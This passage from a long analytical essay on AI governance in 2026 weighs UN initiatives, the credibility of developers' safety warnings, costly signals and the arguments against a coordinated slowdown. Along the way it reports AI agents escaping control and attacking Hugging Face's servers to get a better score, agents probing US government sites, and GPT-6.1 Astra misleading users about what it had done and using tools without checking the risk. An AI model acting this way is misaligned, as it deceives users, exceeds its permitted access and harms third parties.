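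The UN itself has so far contributed expertise. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a study of the Hugging Face attack in September. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such agents under control. The panel cannot inspect companies or make rules, but it may weaken one of Kratsios's arguments, because governments without their own experts can use its findings to understand what they are regulating.

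Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. In July, 111 countries that had never taken part in AI governance talks joined the UN's first Global Dialogue on the subject, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

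On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). That sets a deadline of late November 2027, a few months before Altman's date for early superintelligence. UA.News reports that the framework would include common testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. The call Guterres issued at the end of the summit was more modest, asking countries only to begin discussions.

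Governments have occasionally made international law quickly enough to keep pace with AI. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they took five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it came into force a month later. That convention imposed a single narrow duty, and radioactive dust had already crossed Europe when they negotiated it. An agreement to report AI incidents could be similarly quick, especially now that the United States and China have accepted the principle between themselves. Independent oversight of frontier models would take much longer to negotiate, even with American support. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade Washington to support it.

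## Whether the warnings are credible given developers' interests and conduct

Critics of the developers often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speakers believe their warnings, whether the warnings are true, and whether the speakers should help design the rules. Answering no to one does not settle the others. A developer may exaggerate a danger that is real and growing. Geoffrey Hinton sincerely predicted the end of radiologists' work, but he was wrong. A chief executive who is honest and right about a danger may still draft rules that favor the company.

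Much of the evidence on whether the warnings are true does not depend on developers' motives. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, and a British government institute measured the decline in monitorability. Developers have a mixed record of predicting dates, but that is evidence about their accuracy more than their honesty.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thinks that Amodei believes the warnings, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He does not say that Altman or Musk believe them. He thinks the AI industry should not shape its own regulation, whether or not its leaders are sincere.

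### Fear as advertising

AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* noted that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. A reputation for caution can also attract investors. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said of Amodei's September essay, "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for."

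Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares. It raised $81.3 billion and began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. If its reputation for safety added only 1% to that valuation, the reputation was worth $15 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a similar sequence earlier in the year, when Anthropic raised money, filed to go public and then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Karpf says Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

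The sale cannot explain where Amodei's views came from, because he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Alberto Romero, author of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says Amodei called for regulation long before he was in a position to impose it. The timing of the September essay also has another explanation, because the essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned and less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

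Private remarks by staff are better evidence of sincerity. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear privately, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to express more fear in public than in private. These accounts are good evidence that many researchers are afraid, but weaker evidence about any particular chief executive.

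The warnings also carry risks for developers that ordinary advertising does not. Subscribers suing on antitrust grounds are using the executives' support for a slowdown as evidence. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing the fears of the people building it.

Scientists outside the companies are worried too. In October more than 400 of them, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI and keep a record of failures (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They warned that such incidents would become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure unless AI development changed. Their letter supports the developers' warnings about escaped agents, but that danger is a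 separate question from when superintelligence will arrive.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Her criticism would apply even if every warning were sincere and true. The Los Angeles Times carried the AP report as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

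### Rules that suit their authors

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Regulation can put smaller companies at a disadvantage because much of its cost is fixed. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, they would consume 0.2% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $500 million.

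US officials as well as competitors are suspicious of the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance said their requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. In China, a DeepSeek engineer rejected the call for pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

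In September Karpf described Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". This description fits some of them. Anthropic would gain from tighter chip controls, which hold back its Chinese rivals, and from rules requiring competitors to adopt practices it already follows. But the description is a poor fit for the speed limit Amodei proposed in November, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model for AI research. The wait would most disadvantage the company with the most useful model, and Karpf himself says that Anthropic is winning the race.

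Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is stronger. He argues that they would lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have, and that their pay would compromise their independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would eventually apply to join the company. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators $400,000 too, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

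METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations and refuses payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to ETV Bharat. People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was leaving Anthropic to join METR. He criticized Anthropic, writing that it was "partly a matter of luck" that the company had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Still, a former colleague may find it harder to accuse people he knows. A law could make evaluators more independent by charging developers a levy and having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

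Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing centre, CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more CAISI oversight and planned to choose their own evaluators. The first claim was unfair to OpenAI, which proposed compulsory CAISI testing in June. The second was accurate, and the White House accord signed days later still let companies choose their evaluators.

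People with a stake in a technology have sometimes written good rules for it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government then made similar rules a condition of research funding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but warns that commercial rivals hold back much less often than scientific ones. Excluding developers from drafting AI rules would be a mistake, because they know things about their models that regulators need to learn, but it would be worse to let them set the thresholds or pick the inspectors. OpenAI accepted much of this in June, when it said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

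### Which actions are costly signals

Anyone can claim to hold a belief, so economists look for costly signals, which are actions that would be worthwhile only to someone who really held it. Suppose a developer would gain $15 billion from appearing careful, and a sincere developer would also value the reduction in risk at $10 billion. A safety measure that cost $20 billion would then be worthwhile only to the sincere developer.

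| Cost of the action | Developer that only wants to look careful | Developer that believes the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Does it | Does it |
| $20 billion | Refuses | Does it |
| $30 billion | Refuses | Refuses |

An observer can tell a sincere developer from an insincere one only by the action that costs $20 billion. The more a company can earn from a reputation for safety, the more it has to give up to prove that it is sincere. Refusing to give up $30 billion does not prove that a developer is insincere. Even a perfect signal would show only what a developer believes, and that belief might be mistaken.

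The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* describes an extreme case in which Anthropic halts its work alone, puts its share sale on hold and loses 50% to 70% of its value. At Anthropic's real valuation in November, the loss would be $750 billion to just over $1 trillion. No developer has done anything comparable.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It was the company's second halt in three months. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* describes an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI had also put its largest planned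 reinforcement learning run on hold, partly because early results suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

These pauses used up time on expensive computers while competitors kept working. However, lawmakers were pressing OpenAI about its escaped agents, so even a cynical company might have paused. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Pausing is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity.

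Days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done and used outside tools without checking when this could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. But it hoped to reuse the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that cared only about sales might also have held back an agent that lied to its customers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

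Altman also said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. Postponing a share sale can be very costly, but he added that OpenAI felt no pressure to sell. Investors might also have paid less so soon after the incidents.

Anthropic's delay is a weaker signal. On 30 November the company said it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that Anthropic gave up little. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not have helped sell them in the offering or lowered the price the company received.

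Anthropic admitted evaluators from METR and allowed them to publish, two weeks before the listing, their finding that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. This was awkward because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Shareholders may have liked the finding, though, since Anthropic advertised a "virtuous cycle" in its filing for the share sale, in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Anthropic had also redacted much of the evidence. Embedded evaluators would be a much better signal of credibility if Anthropic could not remove them or censor their reports.

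An AI developer risks little by asking for binding laws while Congress is unlikely to pass them. It would risk much more if a bill were close to passing and it still supported the parts that would hurt it most.

### Releases and a withdrawn promise

The same companies have kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, all shortly before Amodei's first essay on pacing. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out after it. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counted 10 to 12 new or updated models from the main American developers that month, and 16 from ten Chinese companies. TechRadar complained that no supporter of pacing had named a model it would delay. The criticism was fair in mid-September, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each named one since.

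A count of releases is a crude measure of speed, because it gives a small variant the same weight as a major advance, and a company may have finished training a model months before launching it. METR's measurement of progress inside Anthropic is more damaging, but it mostly covers the months before Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its safety policy is harder to defend. In 2025 the company pledged not to release updates to Claude until it met strictly defined safety requirements, according to TIME (2025). The revised policy dropped the commitment to pause on its own without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would still hold back dangerous AI, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.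 The promise would therefore lapse when competition was closest and the temptation to cut corners was greatest.

The change is consistent with the developers' third premise. If a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead, a promise to stop regardless might make the world less safe. But that promise was also the commitment most likely to show that Anthropic would act on its warnings against its own interests, and Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had told TIME that competitors who saw the policy working would feel more pressure to copy it. By the same reasoning, they could now copy the weaker version.

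Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that helped create the Remote Labor Index, also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Seeking amendments is not necessarily hypocritical. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow the state's power to act against developers before any harm had occurred, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model before it does harm, so Anthropic has moved towards stricter rules on the point it had resisted most. Brockman's record is harder to reconcile with his recent proposals, because in 2025 he helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

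Developers' continued racing is weak evidence about their motives, because both greed and sincere fear can lead them to race. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who still works there, gives a mixture of reasons, including commercial incentives and the belief that other developers are less responsible.

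### Critics who want the developers to do more

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its signatories a "rare coalition". They include leaders of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so their joint signature is better evidence of distrust than of support for any policy. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement singles out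 Anthropic because the company presents itself as a safety company. A developer that raced just as fast without making promises could not be accused of hypocrisy, but it might be more dangerous.

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Altman promised independent evaluators on the day Amodei called for them, which gives the "Race to the Top" theory some support. Seventeen days later, the White House accord committed six companies to outside auditors or evaluators. The case for Anthropic also depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it, which is much harder to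 know.

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) asks researchers to stop helping the AI race. Bengio rejects both the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally, because he thinks none of the companies is prepared to build it safely. He writes that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own, but that their actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice".

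Bengio has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is asking to leave. LawZero has no shareholders, though, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

If enough leading researchers left, the companies would struggle to replace them, and the race might slow. But the remaining staff might be less likely to object to a dangerous training run if only the most worried people left. Bengio acknowledges that staff have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will reduce the chance of disaster. Whether it is better to leave probably depends on the job. A researcher who mainly makes models more capable speeds up the race more than one who can delay an unsafe release, and gives up less influence over safety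 by leaving.

Kokotajlo worries that the companies' warnings could prevent action. He told the Associated Press that the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will that might otherwise do some good. A voluntary accord could have this effect if it persuaded legislators that the problem was under control.

### Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Zuckerberg argued that the industry did not need to slow down together. He wrote in a post that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). Companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to AP (2026). He therefore expects any laboratory that neglects alignment to fall behind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, has gone further, saying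 they should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company delayed for several months to improve its security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. His example is a good reply to the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. He is also right that other companies can hire independent evaluators without waiting for an agreement. But Meta delayed a product, whereas Amodei and Altman worry mainly about what a company does with its models before releasing them.

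Market pressure works best on faults that customers notice and dislike. GPT-6.1 Astra had such faults, and OpenAI withdrew it. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm from an attack by agents that were trying to get a good score, but it was not a customer choosing which agent to use. A buyer might even prefer an agent that takes shortcuts that harm other people, as long as it finishes the job.

Liability is meant to protect those strangers by making a company pay for the damage it does to them. It works poorly if a court cannot trace the harm to a developer or if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. The botnet Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and after a catastrophe on the scale Hubinger describes, nobody would be left to sue. Even for ordinary harms, a company may pay only years later. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle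 claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. Both services had by then been running for well over a decade.
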